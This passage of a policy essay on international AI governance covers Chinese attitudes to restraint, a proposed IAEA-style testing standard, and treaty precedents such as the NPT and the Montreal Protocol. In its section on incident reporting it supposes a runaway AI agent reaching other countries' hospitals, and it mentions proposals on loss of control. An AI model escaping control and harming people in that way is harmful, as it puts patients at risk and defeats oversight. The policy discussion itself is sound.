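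Other Asian countries could help with enforcement. South Korean companies make much of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply materials and machines for making chips. Data centres in Southeast Asia could report very large training runs, including those of Chinese customers. But Malaysia and Indonesia, which both signed the WAICO agreement, would want something in exchange for policing their data centres' customers.

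Chinese experts disagree about restraint. Yao, Zhang and Yi Zeng have backed ways to delay or stop dangerous work, but Cai would limit inspections, and Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek felt forced to race. State media treated Amodei's September essay mainly as a demand for tighter chip controls.

People at Chinese companies told Graylin in July that if the United States cared about safety, it would sell them more chips, because developers short of computing power test less thoroughly. They also doubted that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain much support from Chinese regulators, who might be more interested in stopping criminals and terrorists. Triolo was more hopeful after the same conference, calling Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "groundbreaking". These conversations took place before the open letter and Amodei's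 essay, so they show the attitudes those proposals would face, not reactions to the proposals themselves.

The Indian commentator MK supported the calls for a slowdown, provided that countries without frontier companies had a say and that the rules did not protect American and Chinese leads. An agreement between Washington and Beijing alone would fail the first condition and might well fail the second.

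Several people Graylin met in Shanghai suggested, without prompting, an international standard for testing AI models, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. This proposal might suit both Chinese experts and people like MK. The standard would not slow anyone down by itself, but governments could later agree to delay models that failed the test. This would let them negotiate the test and the penalty separately.

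### Breadth and strictness

Existing AI governance bodies with fewer members do not consistently have stricter rules. GPAI and Pax Silica select their members but place few binding obligations on them. The Council of Europe's treaty is binding and open to countries worldwide, but governments have been slow to ratify it. WAICO's members will have binding duties, which so far mostly concern money and procedure. Small groups have not produced strict rules on frontier AI either, because the United States and China have not wanted such rules in a group of any size.

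Broad membership makes strict rules harder to agree on when every member has a veto. WAICO's two-thirds vote is one way to avoid this problem, though a powerful country that loses a vote can ignore the result or leave.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines nearly universal membership with strict duties, and the strictest fall on countries without nuclear weapons. These countries accept inspections in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament by the members that have the weapons. This exchange could serve as a model for governments that want capacity-building from an AI agreement, but a treaty on frontier AI would have to put its strictest duties on the countries that have the technology, which are much harder to pressure.

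The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is a more encouraging case because it restricted the big producers. It limited trade in the banned chemicals with countries outside it and gave developing countries extra time and, later, money. Every UN member eventually joined. But industry had substitutes for the chemicals, and nobody has a safe substitute for a more capable AI model.

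The number of countries an agreement needs also depends on its subject. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, NATO and two other bodies, argues for cooperation in one domain at a time instead of a comprehensive agreement on principles. Screening of synthetic DNA orders has to be strict and cover many countries, since a terrorist will look for a supplier that doesn't check its customers. A limit on the largest training runs could start with the few countries that have the necessary computers and chips. A channel for reporting AI incidents can work between two governments, as long as someone warns other countries when an incident affects them, such as when a runaway AI agent reaches their hospitals.

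Including more countries in AI governance does not have to mean weaker rules, but for frontier training it probably does for now. Waiting for 193 governments to agree would give Washington and Beijing an excuse to do nothing. But if they made the rules alone, they would later need cooperation from the countries that host data centres and supply parts, and the Geneva consultation suggests that many governments would ask for training and computing power in return. The two powers could offer these at the start, when they would look less like a bribe.
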